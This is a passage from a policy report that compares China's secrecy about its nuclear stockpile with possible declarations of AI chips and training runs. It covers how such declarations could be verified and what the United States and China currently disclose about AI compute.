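Secrecy has sometimes harmed China itself, for no clear strategic purpose. A Japanese professor estimated in 2009 that fallout from Chinese nuclear tests had probably killed at least 190,000 people. Public data at the time implied that China had set off its largest bombs at ground level, where an explosion draws up soil and produces far more fallout. Hui Zhang's later history of the programme shows that the largest bombs exploded at around 2,000 metres or above, which suggests that the estimate is much too high. Beijing could have published those heights decades ago. Zhao also writes that soldiers supporting the test site were never told about the dangers of radiation, probably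 because of secrecy.

The same political system has accepted hundreds of chemical inspections, which is a counterexample to Zhao's explanation. The explanation can still hold if the habit of secrecy is specific to the nuclear programme, whose workers lived for generations in closed, guarded settlements. The state also honours its nuclear scientists as models of patriotism, which makes the programme harder for other officials to question.

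The United States also kept its current stockpile total secret throughout the Cold War, so the practice is not uniquely Chinese. A one-party state may have fewer people able to challenge secrecy. No Chinese organisation is known to petition Beijing for the total the way the Federation of American Scientists petitions Washington.

### Hiding a bid for parity

More worryingly, Beijing may want to match the United States and be hiding its plans so that Washington doesn't respond in time. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, collects statements by American officials that support this reading. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that China had more launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States and would probably at least triple its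 stockpile by 2035. Trump said in October 2025 that China would equal the United States in nuclear weapons within five years.

China still says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum it needs, although its arsenal has more than doubled since 2019. It has also said that it wants a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) thinks this goal raises doubts about whether China still seeks only a stable balance with the United States.

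Whether China is close to parity depends on what is being counted:

- In launchers for intercontinental missiles it is already ahead, though many of its launchers are probably empty.
- Three times the current stockpile would be roughly 1,800 warheads, about the number the United States has deployed today. China, which is thought to keep nearly all its warheads in storage, would have to deploy every one to match it.
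- The same 1,800 would be slightly less than half of the full American stockpile.

Trump's forecast is not credible for total warheads, and Zhang considers parity impossible. To reach 3,700 by the end of 2030, China would have had to add more than 600 warheads a year, but its fastest recent growth was about 100 a year. The additional 3,100 warheads would also require at least three times as much plutonium as China is thought to have.

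Chinese officers must have expected American intelligence satellites to see construction on the scale of the silo fields in open desert, but they could still hide how many missiles they meant to put inside, and when. Kristensen and colleagues still list both the final number of silos and the share that China will load among the main uncertainties in any forecast.

China may have no detailed plan to hide. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026), Tong Zhao argues that widening gaps in perception have shaped the US-China nuclear relationship more than deliberate design has. Zhao thinks Xi believes, more from intuition than analysis, that a stronger arsenal will steady relations with the United States. Zhao also thinks few people in Beijing can test that belief. If Zhao is right, Chinese leaders may not have decided how many warheads they ultimately want.

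Zhao and Hui Zhang disagree about how far the buildup departs from the past. Zhang thinks the early leaders' restraint was sincere, citing Zhou Enlai's statement in 1957 that China was not in a race with the nuclear powers. Zhao thinks China kept its arsenal small mainly because it was poor, and quotes Mao's remark that there was little point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". If Zhang is right, the buildup should slow once China trusts its ability to retaliate, and American restraint on missile defence would help. If Zhao is right, a slowdown is less likely, because China is now rich and its military has long wanted a larger force. Either could be right even if China has not secretly decided to match the American stockpile.

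### What each explanation predicts as the force grows

If China is mainly protecting a vulnerable force, it should become more open as that force becomes safer. Hiding which of its 320 silos are loaded makes an attacker use 440 more warheads if only 100 are loaded, but no more if all of them are. The ability to launch on warning would also make concealment less valuable, though it would create a risk of launching on a false alarm. China would still want to hide its mobile missiles and submarines, but it would have little reason to keep the size of its stockpile secret. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, whom Rust cites, argued in 2025 that China's growing confidence in its arsenal might soon let it take part in measures to reduce nuclear risk.

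If China is withholding the size of its stockpile as a bargaining chip, we would expect it to release the number as part of an exchange. A deal would become easier as the gap between the Chinese and US stockpiles narrowed. The new dialogue is the first good test of this explanation. A Chinese proposal to trade data, or even a question about what the United States would give in return, would support it.

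If China is hiding a bid for nuclear parity, it would probably stay vague until it was too late for Washington to respond. It might then disclose more, because a force that can match the American one deters better when everyone knows about it. If the secrecy is mostly habit, the size of the arsenal should make little difference to disclosure. Officials would keep treating the total as secret until a leader saw some advantage in publishing it.

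So far China has become more willing to show its weapons, but no more willing to disclose how many it has. Since 2024 it has released footage of a missile test, revealed several classified weapons and let an officer talk about silos on television. Both a more confident force and one preparing to compete with the United States might do this, so the displays don't help much in choosing between the explanations.

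China has never published the size of its stockpile for any year, even in the 1980s, when it built the force to deter the Soviet Union. Its silence about old totals is more informative about its motives than its silence about current ones, because a figure for 1985 would be almost useless to an attacker today, would give away little in a negotiation and would not reveal any plan for parity. The figure might help analysts estimate how much fissile material China had left over, but only slightly, so habit is the best explanation for withholding it.

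China's secrecy seems to come mostly from habit and fear of a first strike. Fear better explains why it hides the locations of its weapons, while habit better explains why it doesn't publish a stockpile total. China is therefore unlikely to publish a current total before 2030, even if it fills its silos. Starting with a total for a past year, as the US Energy Department did in 1993, would be easier and would be an early sign that the habit was weakening.

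## What a declaration of AI compute or training runs would contain and how it could be checked

A government could make two kinds of declaration about AI. A compute declaration would list the chips on its territory by type, number, owner and site, much as the New START database listed missiles. A training-run declaration would state how much computation a developer used, when, where and perhaps for what purpose. Inspectors could check much of a chip list with existing methods, but most proposed methods for checking a training run still need years of development.

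### What a list of chips would contain

A declaration's entry for Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia might list about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older Ascend 910B chips, in three buildings, with Huawei as the owner. Huawei has not published these numbers. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated them for the research group Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*.

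Chips differ so much in speed that a count alone is a poor measure of computing capacity. Analysts convert each type into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak speed by that of NVIDIA's H100. An Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 and NVIDIA's newer B300 as about 2.5, so a million B300s have more than three times the capacity of a million 910Cs. A declaration that left out chip types, or mixed chip counts with H100-equivalents, could be badly misleading. For example, Koopmanschap and Barten describe Epoch AI's world total of 20.2 million as a number of chips and attribute 1.12 million of them to China. Both figures are probably H100-equivalents, because Huawei alone had sold about 1.5 million Ascend chips by March 2026.

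The "owner" column needs a definition too. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the chips they use from cloud companies. American companies also build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies can rent capacity outside China. The chips on American soil, the chips American companies own and the chips American developers use would give three different totals, just as "the US arsenal" can mean several numbers. The parties would also have to decide whether to count chips still in warehouses.

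A chip list would show rivals how much capacity a company has and how fast it is expanding. An adversary could use the list to choose which sites to sabotage or strike. Neither harm seems very large for the biggest sites, since outsiders already estimate their capacity and publish their locations. The harm would be greater for smaller or military sites.

China would have another reason to hesitate. An honest declaration would have to include chips smuggled in despite American export controls. Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese compute leaves these chips out. If the declaration gave serial numbers, American investigators could probably trace some of the sellers.

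### What a training-run declaration would add

The basic figure in a declaration of a training run would be the total number of operations, given with the start and end dates and the sites. The developer might also have to say whether it was training a new model or further training an existing one. For example, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, but it would set a lower ceiling of 10²³ for further training of an existing model.

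Declaring a run in advance would tell competitors that a new model was coming and roughly how large it would be. After its release, they could compare its abilities with the declared compute to judge how efficient the developer's methods were. A government might also have to reveal that its military was training a model, which a list of chips would not show.

The evidence needed to check a declared figure is more sensitive than the figure itself. To confirm that a run took place as declared, a verifier may need to examine the model, its data and its code, which developers guard closely. Researchers are trying to develop an equivalent of the covers that hid warhead designs from New START inspectors, but nothing as simple exists yet.

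### The arithmetic for one cluster

The calculation in a training run is:

FLOP = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful work. It is always well below 100 per cent, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some fail.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's peak speed at 1.60 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which averages about 1.42 × 10¹⁵ for each of the 113,000 chips. Suppose all of them worked on a single run for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation:

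113,000 × (1.42 × 10¹⁵) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is more than 150 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. At this rate, the site would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run in just over four hours.

The same 90 days of work can produce very different declared figures:

| How the developer declares the run | Declared figure |
|---|---|
| One run at the true utilisation of 40 per cent | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
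| One run, with utilisation given as 20 per cent | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Five equal parts at five sites, each reported separately | 1.0 × 10²⁶ each |

If an agreement set a limit of 3 × 10²⁶, the first declaration would break it and the other two would appear to comply. A rule can deal with splitting by requiring developers to add up the compute used at every site that contributed to the same model. Misstated utilisation is harder to correct because chip numbers and dates do not reveal it, so the verifier has to measure what the chips did.

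An honest developer could also report a misleading number. Epoch AI's peak speed is for 8-bit operations. Many developers train with more precise 16-bit numbers, which chips typically process at about half the speed, so the true total for the same 90 days might be 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. A declaration would have to state the number format and whether the total included failed runs and later fine-tuning.

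Outsiders working from satellite images would produce a much wider range of estimates. Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If utilisation is between 20 and 50 per cent, a 90-day run would total between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a tenfold difference.

Small sites also matter if a run can be split. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) worry that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. At 40 per cent utilisation, 5,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so ten such sites could reach the hypothetical limit. Scher and Thiergart therefore think verifiers should focus on tracking chips rather than looking for secret buildings.

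### Production and sales records

Chips are easier to track than buildings partly because few companies make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could in principle record every new chip.

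Without such access, Epoch AI works backwards from NVIDIA's revenue. NVIDIA has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against what each company reports spending on equipment. A government with legal access to the sales records could get much more accurate figures.

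Records become less reliable once chips change hands, because a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world and documents can be forged. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) ranks ten methods that could work within about a year and gives checks on export documents the lowest rating for effectiveness. American export filings also record cumulative shipments rather than what is at a site now. But some foreign data centres with special authorisation to receive American chips must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, so one kind of recurring compute declaration already exists.

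Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million of the 20.2 million would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. If those are H100-equivalents, they would have about 12 times Horinger's capacity. Most are probably in ordinary use by small companies, but sales records alone couldn't prove that.

### What satellites and power data show

Large data centres, like China's silo fields, are easy to watch from above, and public tracking of them is improving quickly. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracked 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent.

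Cottier and Bye counted the cooling towers and chillers at Horinger and estimated how much heat this equipment could remove, which gave the electrical power of the hardware inside the buildings. All three zones of the campus have nearly identical three-storey buildings, but one zone has so few cooling towers that it is unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Coloured traces from moving fans showed that other buildings were operating. To work out which chips were inside, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had installed the ones it had been selling four months earlier.

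The last step is the least certain because no image shows the chips, and the upper end of the resulting range is almost four times the lower end. Analysts could count the silos at Yumen without this uncertainty, although they could not see what was inside either. Horinger was also never secret. Construction began in 2023 after an official ceremony, and the local government announced in September 2026 that another building was complete.

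Satellite images can also expose false announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, to which the silo analyst Matt Korda contributed, compares images with company claims. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, said its steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days before the announcement showed that the foundations were unfinished. The study found images less useful for discovering unknown data centres or tracking activity inside finished ones. For the Colossus site in Tennessee, power estimates based on cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the expected figure was 300.

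Satellite detection becomes unreliable below about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If a state was actively hiding it, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice.

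That detection limit is far too high to enforce the draft treaty's ban. A site with 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half, and a limit of 10²⁷ in about four years. Satellites are therefore much more useful for enforcing a high limit than a low one.

Electricity records can help if the host country shares them, because they show a steady load that is unusual for most buildings. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from weather or climate simulation. Power use also can't give a precise utilisation figure. Epoch AI finds that data centres typically draw an average of 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, and the chips using that power may be training a model or answering users' questions.

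### Counting chips on site

Inspectors can answer most questions about the number of chips by visiting the site. They would choose a random sample from the declared list of serial numbers and look for those chips in the racks. If 3 per cent of the declared chips were missing, a sample of 100 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Scher and Thiergart think governments could start such inspections immediately, and add cameras to check that chips stay where they are.

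Inspectors would need to test equipment as well as read its labels. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that they showed inspectors non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that the equipment works, and the strongest test is to have a running chip identify itself with a secret key stored inside it.

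They also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that had been smuggled to another country would probably miss the deadline. The burden on owners should be small because data centres already replace failed chips. In one study of 1,056 chips, about 0.45 per cent a year needed replacing. This method would hardly work for warheads, because no government would hand one over to a foreign embassy.

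A trusted server can also estimate roughly where some chips are by sending each one a message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network of these servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have tested a basic version on H100s, and NVIDIA is developing its own. The method works only for chips that are installed and connected, and a determined state might interfere with the timing or the servers.

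All these checks start from what a government declares, so they can miss a building it leaves out, just as nuclear inspections can.

### Checking what the chips did

In Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, verification means checking that declared uses of compute are as described and that no large use has gone undeclared. They propose six largely independent "layers", each of which could in principle do the whole job if fully developed:

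| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Needs a great deal of development, and insecure chips may have to be replaced |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Verifiers compare physical measurements with the declared work | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
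| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Until then, verification would rely more on people, and staff reports and interviews are likely to be least dependable in a country that severely punishes disclosure.

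"Compute accounting" is the main idea for checking declared runs. The operator keeps a log of what every chip did, and the verifier repeats a sample of the logged work on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

At Horinger, 113,000 chips would provide about 244 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 490,000 of those, or 0.2 per cent, so the operator would have to account for more than 99.8 per cent of the site's chip-hours to rule one out. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, 80 per cent would be enough. Nobody has shown that compute accounting can reach 99.8 per cent when a state is trying to deceive.

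Papers from 2026 mostly fill in parts of this scheme. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic between a cluster and the outside world, as evidence for later checks. The device would reveal nothing about undeclared clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises the possibility of a developer doing forbidden research on a small secret cluster, then using the results in a run on monitored chips that looks permitted. Inspectors could look for signs of this in logs of the training data.

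Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most needed for a treaty were the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, and software has identified AI training from power and network data with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to disguise it. Counting operations inside the chip itself would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so it would not be widespread before 2032 even if work began now. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test a secure add-on for existing chips in less than two years, but Ansari's April 2026 review still classed this kind of device as needing research and development.

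### Gathering the chips at monitored sites

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty could take effect before these devices are ready because it would give inspectors much more access. Governments would move their AI chips to monitored facilities, and nobody could keep a group of more than 16 H100-equivalents anywhere else. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access. Chips whose use they could not verify would be switched off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

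This would probably work for the chips inside the system, because a verifier doesn't need to understand any code to confirm that a building has no power. But it goes far beyond New START's occasional visits, since foreign inspectors would be permanently inside commercial data centres. It also depends on first finding the chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider the part most likely to fail as limits get lower.

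### How chips compare with warheads

| | Warheads | Silos | AI chips | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to satellites | No, once in storage | Yes, especially during construction | Only indirectly, at large sites | No, apart from heat |
| Countable | Only with official data or inspection | One by one | Roughly from outside, exactly on site | Only after agreeing what counts as one run |
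| Owner | Government | Government | Mostly companies | Mostly companies, often using rented chips |
| Civilian use | None | None | Most uses | Most uses |
| Useful life | Decades | Decades | A few years | Often months before a better model appears |
| Effect of better software | Small | Small | The same chips can train better models | The same FLOP produces a better model |

Private ownership makes chips easier to trace than warheads, because companies report sales to investors and apply for building permits. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Collecting figures from five companies should be manageable for the American government.

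A declaration of chips would be harder to interpret than one of warheads because the same chips can serve commercial customers and train military models. A large number of chips is therefore weak evidence of a government's intentions, and strict limits on them would disrupt ordinary business. The closest precedent for declaring technology with both civilian and military uses is the chemical industry, where China already declares civilian plants and admits inspectors.

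Chip declarations would also go out of date much faster than warhead declarations. *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has been doubling every seven months. If the largest site kept to that pace, a six-month-old declaration would show only about 55 per cent of its current capacity. The US warhead stockpile barely changed between 2017 and 2023. The types of chip in use also change quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the B300 already brought in most of NVIDIA's AI revenue, while the H100's share had fallen below a tenth.

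Better training methods let a developer get more from chips it has already declared, without moving anything. Nuclear weapons have no real equivalent, since a country that puts more warheads on its missiles has to build and install them. Because a fixed FLOP limit would allow steadily more capable models as methods improve, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for experts to revise any such limit regularly.

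In large numbers, AI chips resemble missile silos more than warheads, because they need fixed sites with heavy outdoor equipment, whose construction is visible to satellites. Both kinds of site show what a state could do rather than what it is doing, since a silo may be empty and a data hall may be half full. Chips in a warehouse are as hard to see as warheads in a depot, but warheads can be ready at short notice after years in storage, while chips can't be used until they have power, cooling and a network. The comparison with silos fails for small sites, where a few thousand chips can be as hard to find as stored warheads.

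A training run lasts for weeks or months and leaves behind a model, a file that anyone with access can copy. The chips look the same afterwards. Seismographs can record a nuclear test from other countries, but no distant sensor can measure the FLOP in a training run. A government could therefore declare every chip truthfully, let inspectors count them all, and still conceal what it had trained on them.

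## What the United States and China disclose about AI today

Neither the United States nor China has declared its AI chips or training runs to the other, or publicly offered to. China has been more secretive than the United States about its nuclear weapons, but it publishes a national total for AI computing capacity and the United States does not. In 2025 the United States also abolished a rule that made companies report their largest training runs to the government. The public learns about individual runs mostly from companies, especially those that let anyone download their models.

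### The American reporting rule and its repeal

The United States came closest to a compute declaration in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data was mainly biological. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

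The order covered clusters in a single data centre with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. Huawei's Horinger site would have exceeded that speed, according to Epoch AI's estimate for 8-bit numbers. The order's threshold for training compute was high for its time, and training DeepSeek-V3 took only about 3 per cent of that amount.

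The companies reported in confidence, so the public never saw the figures. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

When officials refuse to publish the warhead total, they still have the number, and their successors can release it. Repealing the AI reporting rule stopped the government from collecting the data, so a later president who wanted to publish the compute used in 2025 would have to ask the companies for it.

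### What the law still requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but does not require developers to state how many they used. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. Companies also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and these summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

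The public can infer a minimum from this law, because any company it covers has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. But the public can't distinguish a training run twice that size from one 50 times that size. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027.

The European Union requires more disclosure under its AI Act. A developer that sells a model in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks after training passes 10²⁵ operations. It must also keep a record of the compute and training time, which the Commission can request. American companies therefore have to give the Commission information that the US government no longer requires. The rule also applies to Chinese developers that sell in Europe, so the Commission could get comparable figures for both countries.

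### A testing framework with few public details

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes it as setting up a framework for companies to work with the government on the risks in their models. Lawfare, an American legal publication, reported in October that the framework gives officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Participation is formally voluntary, but Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system, partly because the Commerce Department had used export controls that June to make the developer Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks.

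Testing a finished model shows what it can do, but not how many chips the developer used or for how long. Companies may also be giving officials those figures. Outsiders can't tell, because the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to the technology news site The Information.

The US government also publishes no total for the country's AI chips. The nearest official figure is for electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the Energy Department funds, estimated in 2024 that data centres of all kinds used 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023.

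### What American companies say about training compute

OpenAI used to publish its training compute routinely. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave a figure of 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Three years later, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Other leading American developers have mostly withheld the same details about the models they sell.

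US companies are more open about models that anyone can download. Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on up to 16,000 H100s. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for download in 2025, it said the larger one had taken 2.1 million H100-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the figure for DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI publishes the number for one product but withholds it for another, which suggests a commercial motive. Once rivals can download a model, they can work out its size themselves, so the company has less to protect.

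### China's national total

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reports the country's "intelligent computing" capacity, meaning the combined peak speed of its AI chips. In January 2026 it put the total at more than 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. If the figure is for 16-bit precision, it would equal about 1.6 million H100s.

Beijing has never given a number like this for its warheads, but this one is hard to use. The total was 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 and doubled in six months, which is fast enough to suggest that the ministry may have begun counting more facilities. Older figures are not comparable. At the end of 2023 China reported 230 EFLOPS for all types of computing, including 70 for AI, but measured them at 32-bit precision, at which AI chips are several times slower. Comparing 70 with 1,590 would therefore greatly overstate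 the growth.

The official figure is also about 40 per cent higher than Epoch AI's count of 1.12 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips, which Epoch AI leaves out, may explain part of the gap. Chinese officials may also be counting older and weaker chips, or machines that are installed but idle. They give no breakdown by chip type, owner or site, and it is unclear whether the total covers military computers.

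Chinese officials have reason to report a high figure for computing capacity, unlike officials in a government trying to hide its strength. In 2023 six ministries set a national target of 300 EFLOPS by 2025, and officials judged against a target tend to count generously. Local governments also compete to attract data centres, which is why Horinger, unlike the silo fields, had an official opening ceremony.

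### Filing rules for Chinese AI services

Chinese regulators learn about AI products mainly through a filing system. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in China has had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers most chatbots. The regulator publishes the names of approved services and their providers, and had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

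The filing deals mostly with content. Companies describe where their training data came from and show that the model refuses to produce prohibited material. No rule requires a company to file when a training run passes a certain size. Models used only internally are exempt, so a developer could do a very large training run without filing anything.

Chinese authorities probably know more than these filings contain. They review the energy use of large new data centres, and state-owned companies run many of the sites. But the authorities publish none of this information for individual clusters, and no foreign government has a right to it.

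### What Chinese developers publish

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, has published more about how it trained DeepSeek-V3 than OpenAI has about the training of any of its leading models since GPT-3. In its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek said it used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek said this figure covers only the final run and excludes earlier research and experiments, but many news stories treated it as the full cost of developing the model.

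Outsiders can check part of the claim. Training a model takes roughly six operations for each active parameter (an adjustable number the model uses to process a given piece of text) and each token (a word or part of a word in the training data). DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The H800 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100. At full speed, DeepSeek's chips could have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in the 2.664 million GPU-hours of the main training phase. The implied utilisation is about 35 per cent, which is normal, so the published figures are consistent with one another. Anyone can download the model and confirm its size, but the only source for the number of tokens is the company itself.

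The same method works for other downloadable Chinese models. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 gives 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion training tokens for the largest version, which implies about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The report does not describe the chips. For the closed American models, neither the active parameter count nor the token count is public.

None of this shows how many chips a company owns. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, but its report would read the same if the company had owned 20,000 more and used them for other work.

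DeepSeek has also been careful about which chips it mentions. In September 2025, it reported in *Nature* that the additional training for its reasoning model R1 cost $294,000 on 512 H800s. It acknowledged in supplementary material that it also had some A100s, an older NVIDIA chip. Chinese companies could legally buy both types until the United States banned their sale to China, the A100 in 2022 and the H800 in 2023, so neither disclosure would incriminate a supplier.

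### Why chip owners in China have something to hide

American export controls have barred China from buying the best AI chips since October 2022. In November 2026 the most advanced NVIDIA chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence was the H200, its "second tier" product, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by AsiaOne. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips.

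The US government knows how many H200s it has licensed but much less about chips that reached China illegally. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

An honest list of chips could help American investigators trace the sellers and lead Washington to blacklist the buyers. American officials could also judge from the number of advanced chips how well the controls were working and, if there were many, learn which routes to close. An owner of smuggled chips would gain nothing from giving them this information.

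DeepSeek may be an example. In February 2026 Reuters quoted a senior American official as saying that the company had trained a new model on NVIDIA's banned Blackwell chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the chips before releasing the model. The official offered no public evidence, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the claim.

Even Chinese-made chips can be awkward to declare. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate American export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. Some owners may also want to hide foreign chips from the Chinese government. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres under construction to use only domestic chips, and those at an early stage to remove foreign ones.

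Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which gives them a reason to hide where they train their models. AsiaOne reported that the Commerce Department restricted such rentals too, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A company that had announced where it rented chips would have made it easier for the department to write that rule.

This motive has no close nuclear equivalent, since nobody can take away a Chinese warhead by prosecuting a supplier. With chips, the United States would receive China's declaration while trying to cut off China's supply. A treaty could partly address this by granting amnesty for chips already in China, but the United States would have to give up evidence for prosecutions and accept that the smuggling had succeeded.

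The motive applies to lists of chips, owners and serial numbers. It hardly applies to a national total, and China publishes one.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) says the two sides discussed how each approached AI safety and managed risk. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) gives a similar account from the Chinese side. China also used the meeting to object to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the two sides produced no joint statement, project or rules.

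Talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Brookings, Bessent said the two governments would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that there would be a dialogue.

Xi's state visit to Washington that September produced the first written result. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese text, has one item on AI, which establishes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) includes the same two promises but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use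 that term, but the Chinese government has continued to use "AI".

Neither text defines an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the United States had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. That standard could still let each government decide which events to report, and an accident inside a secret military project would be the easiest to leave out. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs either, though analysts it cited thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

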